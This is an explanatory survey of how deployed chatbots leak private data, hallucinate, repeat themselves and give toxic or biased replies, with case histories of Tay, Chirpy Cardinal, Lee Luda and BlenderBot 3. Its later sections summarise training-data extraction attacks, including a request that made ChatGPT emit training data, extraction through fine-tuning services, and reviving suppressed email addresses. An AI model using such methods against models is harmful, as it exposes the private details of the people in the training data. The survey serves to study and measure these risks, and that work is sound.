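# Open problems in deployed conversational models: privacy, hallucination, repetition and toxicity

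## What is a conversational model, and what can go wrong with it?

A conversational model is a language model trained or adapted to reply to people in dialogue. A chatbot is a product built on such a model; ChatGPT is the best-known example. The earliest chatbots, such as ELIZA, which played a therapist in 1966, followed handwritten rules instead. *Open-domain Dialogue Generation*, a survey by Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), dates the first neural sequence-to-sequence models to 2015. These models learn from examples to compose a reply instead of picking one from a stored set.

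The training examples are mostly text that people wrote to each other or published online, which includes phone numbers, mistakes, clichés and abuse. Conversational models fail in corresponding ways: they reveal private information, state falsehoods, repeat themselves, and give toxic or gender-biased replies. The chatbots of 2016 to 2022, which learned largely from social media and messaging data, had these problems, and the assistants of late 2026 still have them to some degree.

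### How a model produces a reply

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the conversation so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called decoding uses the scores to pick one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, until the pick is a special marker for the end of the reply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, the paper on a Microsoft model of that name, write the process as a product. If S is the conversation so far (tokens x₁ to xₘ) and R is the reply (tokens xₘ₊₁ to x_N), then

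$$p(R \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its millions or billions of internal numbers, to make the tokens people wrote more probable. The formula has no term for truth, privacy or courtesy, so these affect the model only as far as they affected the people who wrote the text.

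The step from scores to probabilities uses a function called the softmax. For a token with score zᵢ and a setting T, the temperature, it is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the only candidates that matter are "Canberra", with a score of 5, and "Sydney", with a score of 4. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials are about 148.4 and 54.6, so "Canberra" gets 148.4 / 203.0, or 73%, and "Sydney" gets 27%. If the program samples, meaning it draws a token at random according to these probabilities, it will name the wrong city in roughly one reply out of four, even though the model scored the right one higher. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are 88% and 12%, and at T = 2 they are 62% and 38%. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

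Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper on Google's Meena, observed that low temperatures favour common words, which are safe but unspecific, while high temperatures favour rarer words, such as relevant names, but risk picking the wrong ones. Meena sampled 20 candidate replies at a temperature of 0.88 and kept the most probable. They compared this with beam search, which keeps several partial replies and extends the likeliest. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model produced ten candidates under beam search, seven of them variants of "I don't like the ocean, I love it". Sampling from the same model gave answers about snorkelling, fish and the smell of the beach.

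Decoding also affects how often a model gives offensive replies. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) trained two dialogue models on Twitter conversations. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, had marked 3.6% of the entries in this data as offensive. When the models used sampling, 3.6% and 4.1% of their replies were offensive. With beam search the figures fell to 0.5% and 0.2%, so a model's failure rate applies only to the decoding settings used to measure it.

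### Two training recipes

Kann and colleagues distinguish two ways to pretrain a model for dialogue, pretraining being the first and largest stage of training. Developers can pretrain on general text and then adapt the model to conversation, or pretrain on conversation itself. The best-known chatbot models of 2019 and 2020 relied mainly on huge amounts of social media dialogue, whether or not they started from a general model.

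Discussion threads are convenient training material because any path from a post through successive replies can be treated as a conversation. Zhang and colleagues extracted 147 million such exchanges, totaling 1.8 billion words, from Reddit threads from 2005 to 2017. The best-known versions of the model they trained on this data started from GPT-2, a general language model. The researchers removed replies that matched a large blocklist of offensive phrases and left out many forums where offensive content was likely. They still withheld their code for generating replies because the outputs were occasionally toxic, and they warned that the model's replies might reflect gender bias in the data.

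Adiwardana and colleagues trained Meena on 867 million pairs of context and response from public social media, about 40 billion words. They removed messages that a commercial classifier flagged as unsafe or offensive, and any message that occurred more than 100 times. The model passed over the whole dataset 164 times during training, which is relevant to memorisation, the storage of specific training text in a model.

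Facebook's BlenderBot added a second stage of training. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) first pretrained the model on 1.5 billion Reddit comments. None of the nine filtering rules they list targeted offensive language. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These were about 460,000 utterances that paid crowdworkers had written to display personality, empathy or knowledge, under instructions to avoid toxic language. In a test of their smallest model on Reddit conversations, a safety classifier flagged 17.8% of replies before fine-tuning and 9.5% after it, compared with 18.5% of the replies that people had written in the same conversations.

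Social media is no longer central to how conversational models are trained. In pretraining, the model learns language and many facts from a broad mixture of text. Fine-tuning on example dialogues then teaches it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing a document. The third step is preference training, in which people or another AI model choose the better of two replies to the same prompt. In a common version, developers use these choices to train a second model that scores replies, so that the softmax of two scores predicts how likely a rater is to choose each reply. Scores of 5 and 4 would again mean 73% and 27%. The conversational model then produces replies, the second model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more probable.

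Companies disclose the outline of this process more readily than its details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model that reached the European market on 3 September 2026, describes pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. In the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI reports alignment changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. Safety work therefore now involves more than filtering, though what the later stages change inside a model is a separate question.

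Some companies also train on their users' chats, which is another way private conversation enters the data. Users can influence a product less directly too. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, included a router that chose which of several models should answer. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when people switched models and how often they preferred particular responses. Training on this behaviour does not by itself put the text of a chat into a language model.

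### Four kinds of failure

In 2016 Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline after it had posted racial slurs. Henderson and colleagues cited the case a year later in one of the first surveys of what might go wrong with dialogue systems that learn from data. The survey's headings included bias, privacy and safety, but it had no separate heading for repetition or false statements. In 2022 Kann and colleagues listed both as common errors and covered offensive replies and bias separately, under ethics. The public releases of the chatbots Lee Luda and, later in 2022, BlenderBot 3 provided further examples.

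A privacy failure occurs when a model reveals personal information, meaning data that identify someone or that others can link to them. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to recommend a plumber and receive the name and mobile number of a private person whose messages were in the training data. Henderson and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage by hiding ten pairs of sequences, each a five-word key and a five-word secret, among 10,000 technical-support dialogues and training a simple model on the mixture. When given a key, the model produced the matching secret with nearly 100% accuracy, although the planted text made up less than 0.1% of the data. Secrets made of words from the dialogues were harder to recover. The experiment was small and artificial, so it shows that leakage is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

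If the chatbot had invented the plumber's number, the failure would be a hallucination. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or that is not supported by the source it should rest on. For example, a user asks when the town library opened, and the chatbot replies that a shipping magnate founded it in 1911, when the council built it in 1934. If the user supplies the library's leaflet and the chatbot's summary adds Sunday opening hours that the leaflet does not mention, the addition is a hallucination even if the library does open on Sundays.

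Repetition is easier to spot. In a repetition loop, a chatbot asked for help with falling asleep might advise going to bed earlier, then repeat that sentence until it reaches its length limit. Milder forms include echoing the user and returning to stock phrases. Roller and colleagues noticed that BlenderBot tended to copy its partner's life. If a user said they had a dog, it would say that it had one too and loved walking it.

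Toxicity means insulting, hateful, threatening or obscene language, such as telling a user who failed a driving test that idiots should take the bus. A polite reply can also be harmful. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) points out that a conversational model can do harm by agreeing with a user's offensive statement. An ordinary reply such as "Exactly, I couldn't have put it better" becomes harmful when it follows a racist remark.

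Gender-biased replies belong here for the same reason. Suppose two school-leavers with identical grades ask which career to consider, and the model suggests nursing to Emma and engineering to James. Neither reply is unkind and either might be reasonable advice, so a toxicity classifier would pass both. The problem appears only in a counterfactual test, which compares the replies to two prompts that differ in a single attribute, such as the user's gender. Henderson and colleagues noted that bias can be blatant or subtle, and one of their experiments found the subtle kind. They had a language model continue text from the names of 100 stereotypically male or female professions. Of the gendered words that followed, 75% were male after the male-stereotyped professions and 72% after the female-stereotyped ones.

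### Three ways of counting failures

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, which makes it well suited to comparing models. Meena's developers used 1,477 short conversational contexts, and SimpleQA, which OpenAI uses to test for hallucination, has about 4,000 factual questions with short answers. But benchmarks become less useful as models improve. In 2025 OpenAI reported that its recent models scored close to perfectly on its standard set of requests for disallowed content, and that the set was no longer useful for measuring progress.

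The remedy is for developers to test the model on prompts selected as likely to cause trouble. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful replies. Such tests can find weaknesses that casual conversation misses. Roller and colleagues found it relatively easy to goad BlenderBot into factual errors, but these errors seldom appeared in its chats with crowdworkers, which opened with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics.

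Samples of production traffic, which are real users' conversations with a released product, come closest to what people experience. The samples vary with who the users are and what they ask at the time, and someone still has to decide which replies were wrong.

These methods give different failure rates for the same model because an overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of prompts. For example, a hypothetical model might fail on 20% of provoking prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A test made only of provoking prompts would give a failure rate of 20%. If one in a thousand prompts in real use is provoking, the rate in production is 0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 0.1%, or about 0.12%. Both rates are correct, although the first is more than 160 times the second.

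Published hallucination rates for GPT-5 vary just as widely. OpenAI measured one version with web browsing on, both on fixed benchmarks of long factual answers and on ChatGPT traffic. A later OpenAI document gives SimpleQA results for two dated versions.

| Test | GPT-5 version | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact and FActScore, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking | incorrect claims | 0.7–1.0% |
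| ChatGPT production traffic, browsing on | gpt-5-thinking | incorrect claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA | August and October 2025 versions | questions with a hallucinated answer | 49% and 52% |

The figures in the table are not directly comparable, because the prompts and versions differ, and some figures are rates per claim while others are rates per question. The choice of unit matters even within the production sample. OpenAI's older model o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o by share of incorrect claims (12.7% against 12.9%), but worse by share of replies with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

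Measured toxicity also depends on the detector. When Roller and colleagues checked the Reddit-trained model's replies against a list of unsafe words, they found 4.4% unsafe; the classifier gave the 17.8% mentioned above for the same replies. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because classifiers can flag harmless text. One that Henderson and colleagues ran over technical-support chats marked talk of "killing" a computer process as hate speech, and they had to correct the count afterwards.

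## What happened when early models were released to the public?

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, with the persona of a young American woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, Tay used people's responses to refine its conversational model, so anyone who wrote to it also supplied training data.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay's account was parroting racially and politically charged messages, and that it then began generating its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills. That explains the parroting better than it explains the messages Tay generated itself, since a program can repeat a user's slur without having learned anything, but offensive text of its own has to come from something in the model or its data.

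Microsoft confirmed on 25 March that it had taken Tay offline. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised the same day. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, it accidentally re-released the chatbot during a test, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

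### Chirpy Cardinal

The best count of errors from this period comes from Chirpy Cardinal, a much less notorious chatbot that Stanford entered in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for conversational systems. From December 2019 to June 2020, Alexa customers in the United States who said "let's chat" reached one of the competing chatbots at random. Chirpy came second, and half of its conversations lasted less than about two and a quarter minutes.

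Chirpy combined scripted parts with a neural one. See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, studied the neural part, which chatted about everyday matters such as food, family and weekend plans. It used a medium-sized GPT-2, fine-tuned on written conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds with empathy. After a handwritten opening question, the model produced 20 candidate replies per turn. The program discarded repetitive replies and, normally, those without a question, then picked the longest one left. The team kept these discussions to an average of 2.75 chatbot turns because longer ones tended to derail.

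To find out what went wrong, an annotator examined a random sample of 100 replies without seeing how the user had reacted. Fifty-three replies contained at least one of seven kinds of error, and some contained several.

| Error | Example | All 100 replies | 69 replies with no user problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asking about today's plans again after an unclear answer | 6% | 4.3% |
| Redundant question | Asking "Do you have a sister?" after the user mentions playing with one | 12% | 15.9% |
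| Unclear reply | Answering a garbled sentence with "What is it?" | 12% | 7.2% |
| Hallucination | Asking "what kind of sandwich?" when the user has named no food | 17% | 10.1% |
| Ignoring the user | Responding to a request for music by asking about live concerts | 20% | 14.5% |
| Logical error | Being sorry to hear that the user will visit their grandmother | 15% | 17.4% |
| Insult | Asking a user who did nothing that day "Why don't you get a job?" | 1% | 1.4% |
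| Any error | | 53% | 46.4% |

"Hallucination" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It covers replies that the conversation does not support, including those in which the model confuses itself with the user. The annotator did not check facts about the world.

The last column excludes cases in which the user was already dissatisfied or had said something unclear. In 22% of the sample, a human reader could not understand the gist of what the user had said. People trailed off, rooms were noisy, and the speech recogniser produced transcripts such as "maybe go to cost coat" (presumably Costco). The model often responded as if the user had said something more predictable. For example, it responded to an unfinished "well i" as if the user had mentioned a sandwich.

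Most of the faulty replies, though, came when the user had been clear and was not yet annoyed. The percentages imply that 32 of the 69 replies in those situations had an error (46%), compared with 21 of the 31 in difficult situations (68%), so the clearer conversations produced about three in five of the faulty replies. Basic errors were rarer in those conversations, while redundant questions and faulty reasoning were slightly more common.

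The 53% figure is rough because, with a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 63%. A second annotator checked some of the labels and often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.45 on whether a reply had any error and 0.17 on logical errors. See and Manning also expected that a much larger model would have made very different mistakes.

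Users rarely complained about errors. Only 8 of the 53 faulty replies (15%) drew an immediate expression of dissatisfaction, a category that included asking to stop. The rate over all turns was about 12% by the researchers' automatic estimate, so an error made a complaint only a little more likely. Some users patiently explained everyday things to the chatbot, such as what cleaning your room involves. Repetition was the error they tolerated least. Some users also objected to replies in which the annotator could find nothing wrong. For instance, when the chatbot asked what they were up to that day, some asked if it was spying on them.

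See and Manning nevertheless tried to use complaints to choose better replies. They first labelled several hundred thousand user responses, using handwritten rules to recognise some of the complaints. For each response the rules didn't recognise as a complaint, a program found the seven most similar responses in a set that a person had labelled. The score was the share of those seven that were complaints, so three out of seven would give 0.43. They then trained a version of DialoGPT to predict this score before the user responded, from the conversation and the chatbot's reply.

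The predictor was weak, with a correlation of 0.30 between its predictions and the scores. Its predictions had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the reply contained an error, and were more closely related to whether the user was already annoyed. But all the candidate replies for a given turn share the same user and history, so only differences between the replies affect the choice. In 270 conversations where a good answer was possible, an evaluator compared the reply the predictor ranked highest with a randomly chosen alternative. The evaluator preferred the top-ranked reply in 46.3% of cases and the random one in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest. The gain was real but modest, and the Stanford AI Lab wrote that it had not yet built the method into Chirpy.

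### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab used private messages to train Lee Luda (also written Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old college student. It attracted more than 750,000 users on Facebook Messenger in less than a month. In early January 2021, users complained of its vulgar, racist, homophobic and ableist language, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* reported that phone numbers and addresses also appeared in its conversations.

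The messages came from two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love, which analysed people's relationships using their chats on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Scatter Lab had trained Lee Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from around 600,000 users. The company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them.

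Scatter Lab also built a database of about 100 million messages from women in their twenties, from which the chatbot picked its replies. A reply could therefore be an exact copy of a message that a real woman had sent to a friend or partner. A chatbot built this way can leak an address even if its model has not memorised any of its training data.

Scatter Lab argued that users had agreed to this because the terms of the two apps mentioned "New Service Development". The commission disagreed, saying that people logging in to those apps could not have foreseen from this phrase that their messages would end up in a chatbot. In April 2021 it found eight violations of the country's privacy law. The company had also collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

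One violation involved GitHub, a code-sharing site where Scatter Lab had posted AI models and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages from October 2019 to January 2021. The messages contained 22 names without surnames, 34 locations, and details of people's gender and relationships. Korean law allows companies to share pseudonymised data only if it contains no information that could identify someone, and leaving out the surnames did not meet that requirement.

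The commission imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes this as the first sanction against an AI company for indiscriminately processing personal information. The penalties equal about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people.

By 21 January 2021, 286 people had signed up for a group lawsuit, and their first step was to ask a court to preserve the evidence. Scatter Lab planned to destroy the model and the reply database once the investigation was over. This would have protected people's privacy but made it harder for them to prove what had happened.

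Scatter Lab relaunched Lee Luda in 2022. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the plaintiffs damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won each. Even the smallest award was more than 500 times the penalty per affected user. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research", which would not have required consent. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July. Hogan Lovells still listed the case as under appeal in April 2026, and no later ruling has been found.

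### BlenderBot 3

Meta was more cautious when it released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022. The demonstration was open only to adults in the United States, who had to acknowledge that the chatbot might make untrue or offensive statements. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). Meta started from a general language model whose pretraining data included Reddit discussions, then fine-tuned it on public collections of dialogues and questions, many written by crowdworkers. The chatbot could search the internet and store notes about the user. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both the user's message and the planned reply, and if either looked unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject.

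Offensive replies still got through. Meyer (2022) reported in *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* that within days of BlenderBot 3's release, users had seen it repeat anti-Semitic tropes and deny that Donald Trump had lost the 2020 election. It also told people that it was a Christian and a plumber. Its descriptions of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

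Users could mark any message with a thumbs down and choose a reason. Shuster and colleagues report results for an early sample from the largest version, and Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports them for a larger set of messages a few days after the launch.

| Reason for the flag | Early sample, 9,197 messages | After launch, 260,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic or ignoring the user | 1.15% | 1% |
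| Nonsensical or incorrect | 1.10% | 1.36% |
| Rude or inappropriate | 0.16% | 0.11% |

The replies that made the news were thus a small part of what users disliked. The safety system may have caused some of the off-topic replies, since Meta acknowledged that avoiding sensitive subjects can make a chatbot seem off-topic.

These rates probably understate the problem. Only a quarter of participants gave any feedback, and Chirpy's users had let most errors pass without comment. When Shuster and colleagues showed crowdworkers a sample of replies that users of a smaller version had liked, at least one of three crowdworkers disliked the reply in 30% of cases. Crowdworkers agreed with users more often about the replies users had disliked, at 79%.

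Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within days, but Meta kept its demonstration running. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that public tests were necessary for building robust systems. The company had collected 70,000 conversations by 8 August, and the total later passed 353,000. Meta's researchers used the conversations to study how a model can learn from user feedback.

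### What lab tests had missed

One reason is that small tests can miss rare failures. In one of Meta's tests, crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each model and rated about 800 replies. They were not asked about rudeness, but even if they had been, a rate of 0.11% would produce an average of 0.9 inappropriate replies in a sample of that size, with a 41% chance of none. The same rate produces 286 inappropriate replies in 260,000 messages.

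Meta also ran tests designed to provoke bad replies. With the safety filters off, automatic tools flagged 1.1% of the largest model's replies to harmless messages and 27.8% of its replies to deliberately provocative unsafe ones, compared with 16.1% of the first BlenderBot's replies to the provocative messages. These tests could not predict how often the public would be provocative, which turned out to be quite often. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 to be bad and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of all messages. At Stanford, more than 10% of conversations with Chirpy contained profanity or overtly offensive language from the user.

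Chirpy's users also spoke aloud, in homes with background noise, whereas crowdworkers usually typed. In Lee Luda's case, rating the replies could not have revealed the main problem, because a tester who received a stranger's address in a fluent, friendly message could not tell from the text whether the address was real or whether the person who wrote it had agreed to its use.

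## How does a model come to repeat private details?

Training makes the tokens that people wrote more probable by minimising a total penalty, L. Each token adds −log₂ p to it, where p is the probability the model gave that token:

$$L = -\sum_{n} \log_2 p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

Suppose the training data contain the message "The door code is 4071". A model that has learned English can predict most of the words fairly well, but the digits follow no rule. If the model gives all ten digits an equal chance, each digit of the code adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, to the loss, for a total of 13.3 bits. Learning more about grammar or the world cannot reduce this loss, but memorizing the code can. If the model gives each correct digit a probability of 90%, the loss on the code falls to 0.6 bits. In training, this reduction counts as much as an equal reduction from learning something useful.

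Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, showed that even a very small model can memorise a secret from its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news. Their model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to store the whole text, but it completed the number when given the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits. They had stopped training when the model's predictions on new text were at their best, so the memorisation was not due to overtraining, a common explanation in which a model trains on its data for so long that those predictions get worse.

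### Memorisation, extraction and lucky guesses

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, in which a model stores text, from extraction, in which the model reproduces the stored text in its output. People often confuse the two, but a model can memorise text that nobody ever manages to extract.

A model can also produce a correct detail that it has not memorised. If someone asks for the email address of Maria Jensen at Norvik, the model might guess it correctly by combining her name with the company's. The difference may not matter to Jensen, but it affects the remedy, because removing her messages from the training data would not prevent such a guess.

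A long match with the training data usually shows that a model has memorized a passage of ordinary prose. Cooper gives the field's standard as a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, which is too long to be a coincidence. The prompt must not contain the passage, because the model could then simply copy it. Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so they need a different test.

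In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. They prompted multilingual models with the 100 tokens that came before email addresses and phone numbers in the models' training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. By the researchers' measure, the prompt already contained about 90% of the answer for the email addresses it got right, compared with 50% for the ones it missed. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two.

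When Luo and colleagues counted only the cases with few such clues, recovery fell to almost zero in all 32 languages. This suggests that earlier studies overestimated memorisation. The stricter test may miss some real cases, though, because a model can memorise an address that resembles its owner's name.

### Measuring exposure

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting random secrets, as Henderson and colleagues did with their keys. Carlini and colleagues then rank all the possible secrets by how probable the model finds them. If R is the set of candidates, the exposure of the true secret is

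$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, which is the maximum. If it ranks 100th, its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Someone who tried the codes in the model's order would find it on the 100th attempt, compared with an average of about 5,000 attempts in random order. A code that the model has not memorised could land anywhere in the ranking, so half of these codes would have an exposure of 1 bit or less.

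A secret can have high exposure and still not appear in the model's output. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues planted a nine-digit number, and the model ranked it first among a billion candidates. The number began with 2, but the model's most likely first digit was 0, so greedy decoding would have got the first digit wrong. A casual user would probably not have seen the number, but a systematic search could have found it.

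### What makes memorisation more likely

The best-known factor is repetition. Carlini and colleagues planted a number in the training data of a translation model and found that the model had fully memorised it after four copies. Dataset size also matters. The same researchers tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. After training on a billion word sequences, the model showed no sign of having memorised a phrase that occurred once, and even 10,000 copies raised the phrase's exposure to only 10 bits, well short of what extraction would have required.

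Larger models tend to memorise more. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of the same model on medical dialogues containing invented personal details. They counted how often a person's email address was among an attacker's first five guesses. Fine-tuning lowered this share by 0.6 percentage points for the 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points for the 7-billion model and 13.8 points for the 14-billion model.

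A longer prompt can also bring out memorised text, though less so in conversational models. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) gave Llama 2 models between 50 and 200 tokens of the text that preceded an address in the Enron emails, a public collection of company messages. The general-purpose versions leaked more addresses as the context grew, while the chat versions leaked far fewer and were little affected by its length. The researchers suggest that safety training explains the gap.

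In conversational data, memorisation also depends on who mentions the private detail. During fine-tuning, the training loss is normally computed only on the assistant's reply, with the user's message as context. If a user gives a booking code and asks for a confirmation letter, the model can predict the code in the reply by copying it from the message, so training puts little pressure on the model to memorise it. If the code appears only in the reply, the model has to memorise it to predict it.

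Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested this at OpenAI by adding four-digit codes to customer-service examples for a bank. When the code was visible in the customer's message, its median exposure, a measure of memorisation, stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When they masked the code in the message but left it in the reply, exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 bits within 16 appearances. This suggests that a company that removes phone numbers from users' messages but not from the replies could make memorisation worse.

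The same experiments show why a single exposure score is hard to generalise. Codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for codes that appeared eight times in the last fifth. But when the training adjustments shrank over time, as they often do in practice, the early codes scored 8.8 bits and the late ones 1.3. Exposure also depended on the other secrets in the data. Codes that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum when some of the others appeared more often.

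### Extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known extraction studies. In 2021, a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered individual training examples from GPT-2 by having it continue snippets of internet text and picking out the continuations that looked most like memorised data. Extracting data from ChatGPT was harder because its later training had taught it to answer instead of continuing documents. In 2023, a team led by Milad Nasr found an unusual request that disrupted this behaviour and made ChatGPT output training data.

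Researchers later removed the obstacle more directly by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service for customising models. Cooper, who worked on that research, reports that the fine-tuned model reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles, and notes that it was no longer the model the public was using.

Models can also repeat their fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that openly available models often reproduced their fine-tuning examples almost exactly. Counting only close matches in wording would have missed at least nine-tenths of these, because small changes, such as different wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, lowered the similarity score. A phone number with one wrong digit reveals little, but a reworded medical history may still reveal everything. The attacker in this study had to control the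 hidden formatting that separates users' messages from replies, which closed products don't normally allow.

### Personal details in dialogue data

Zhang and colleagues studied task bots, which help people make bookings. During a conversation, the bot keeps a structured record of the user's request, such as a Spanish restaurant for three people at 19:00, along with a contact number. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 8,438 dialogues from a public research collection, then tried to recover these records.

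Both attacks assumed that the attacker could see the probabilities of the bot's next tokens and could make it start writing a record without any conversation. In the untargeted attack, the attacker had nothing else. In the targeted attack, the attacker also knew part of a real record, for example from a leaked log, and tried to obtain the rest. Precision is the share of the attacker's 100 most promising results that matched the training data.

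| Attack | Precision for single values | Precision for whole records |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, existing ranking methods | up to 67% | up to 26% |
| Untargeted, the researchers' ranking method | up to 76% | up to 42% |
| Targeted, best case | 100% | over 70% |

These figures are less alarming than they sound. A value counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, so "Friday" would count just as a phone number would. A record counted as correct if it matched part of a real one, and the correct records in the first row contained fewer than three details on average. One of these records gave only a train on Friday for two people. The precision figures may also include lucky guesses.

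The study identified a way in which dialogue data create repetition. Developers often split a conversation into one training example per turn, each including the conversation up to that point. A restaurant that the user names in the first turn of a ten-turn conversation can therefore appear in ten examples, even though the user mentioned it once. For this reason, details from the start of a conversation were easier to extract from the model.

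Furukawa and Oprea accounted for guessing by running the same attack on the model before and after fine-tuning. They took medical and legal questions from Reddit, invented a consistent identity for each user, and added turns in which the assistant used the person's details, for instance to write to a doctor. The attacker always knew the target's name and could see token probabilities, but not the model's parameters. The table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's first 50 guesses in the medical data, for a 7-billion-parameter model.

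| What the attacker knew | Email address, before and after | City, before and after | Date of birth, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 7.9% → 15.9% | 11.1% → 15.7% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Name and a few keywords about the medical problem | 11.3% → 21.0% | 12.2% → 19.8% | 0.3% → 0.4% |
| The whole conversation with personal details removed | 9.0% → 20.8% | 8.0% → 22.6% | 0.0% → 2.6% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the chance of finding an email address, so the model had learned something about these particular people. The attacker would still have up to 50 candidates and would not know for certain which was right. Given a name and five guesses, the attacker found the email address 4.6% of the time, up from 2.5%. Dates of birth remained almost impossible to recover. Some of the added tasks, such as editing a draft email, put the details in the user's message, which may have limited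 memorisation in the way Schwarzschild and colleagues describe.

Commercial models can also leak this way. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on the medical data through its public interface, which returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Given only a person's name, they found that person's email address within 50 guesses in 13.2% of cases, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

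### Old leaks can return

A model may stop revealing a detail without losing it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small open models on names and email addresses from the Enron collection, then trained them further on unrelated text, which made the addresses harder to recover. They then simulated an attacker who could fine-tune the model and see its token probabilities. The attacker knew what kind of information to look for and the format of the answers, but had no real addresses to train on.

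The attacker fine-tuned each model on 50 of its own guesses, which raised the number of addresses recovered, out of 100, by between 6 and 21. The largest gain was in a version of GPT-2, which went from 42 to 63. The same fine-tuning did not help a matching model that had never seen the addresses, which guessed 13 correctly both before and after. The extra 21 therefore depended on what the first model had seen in its earlier training. Recovery also rose to 57 when the attacker's examples used only the names of people who were in neither the original data nor the test.

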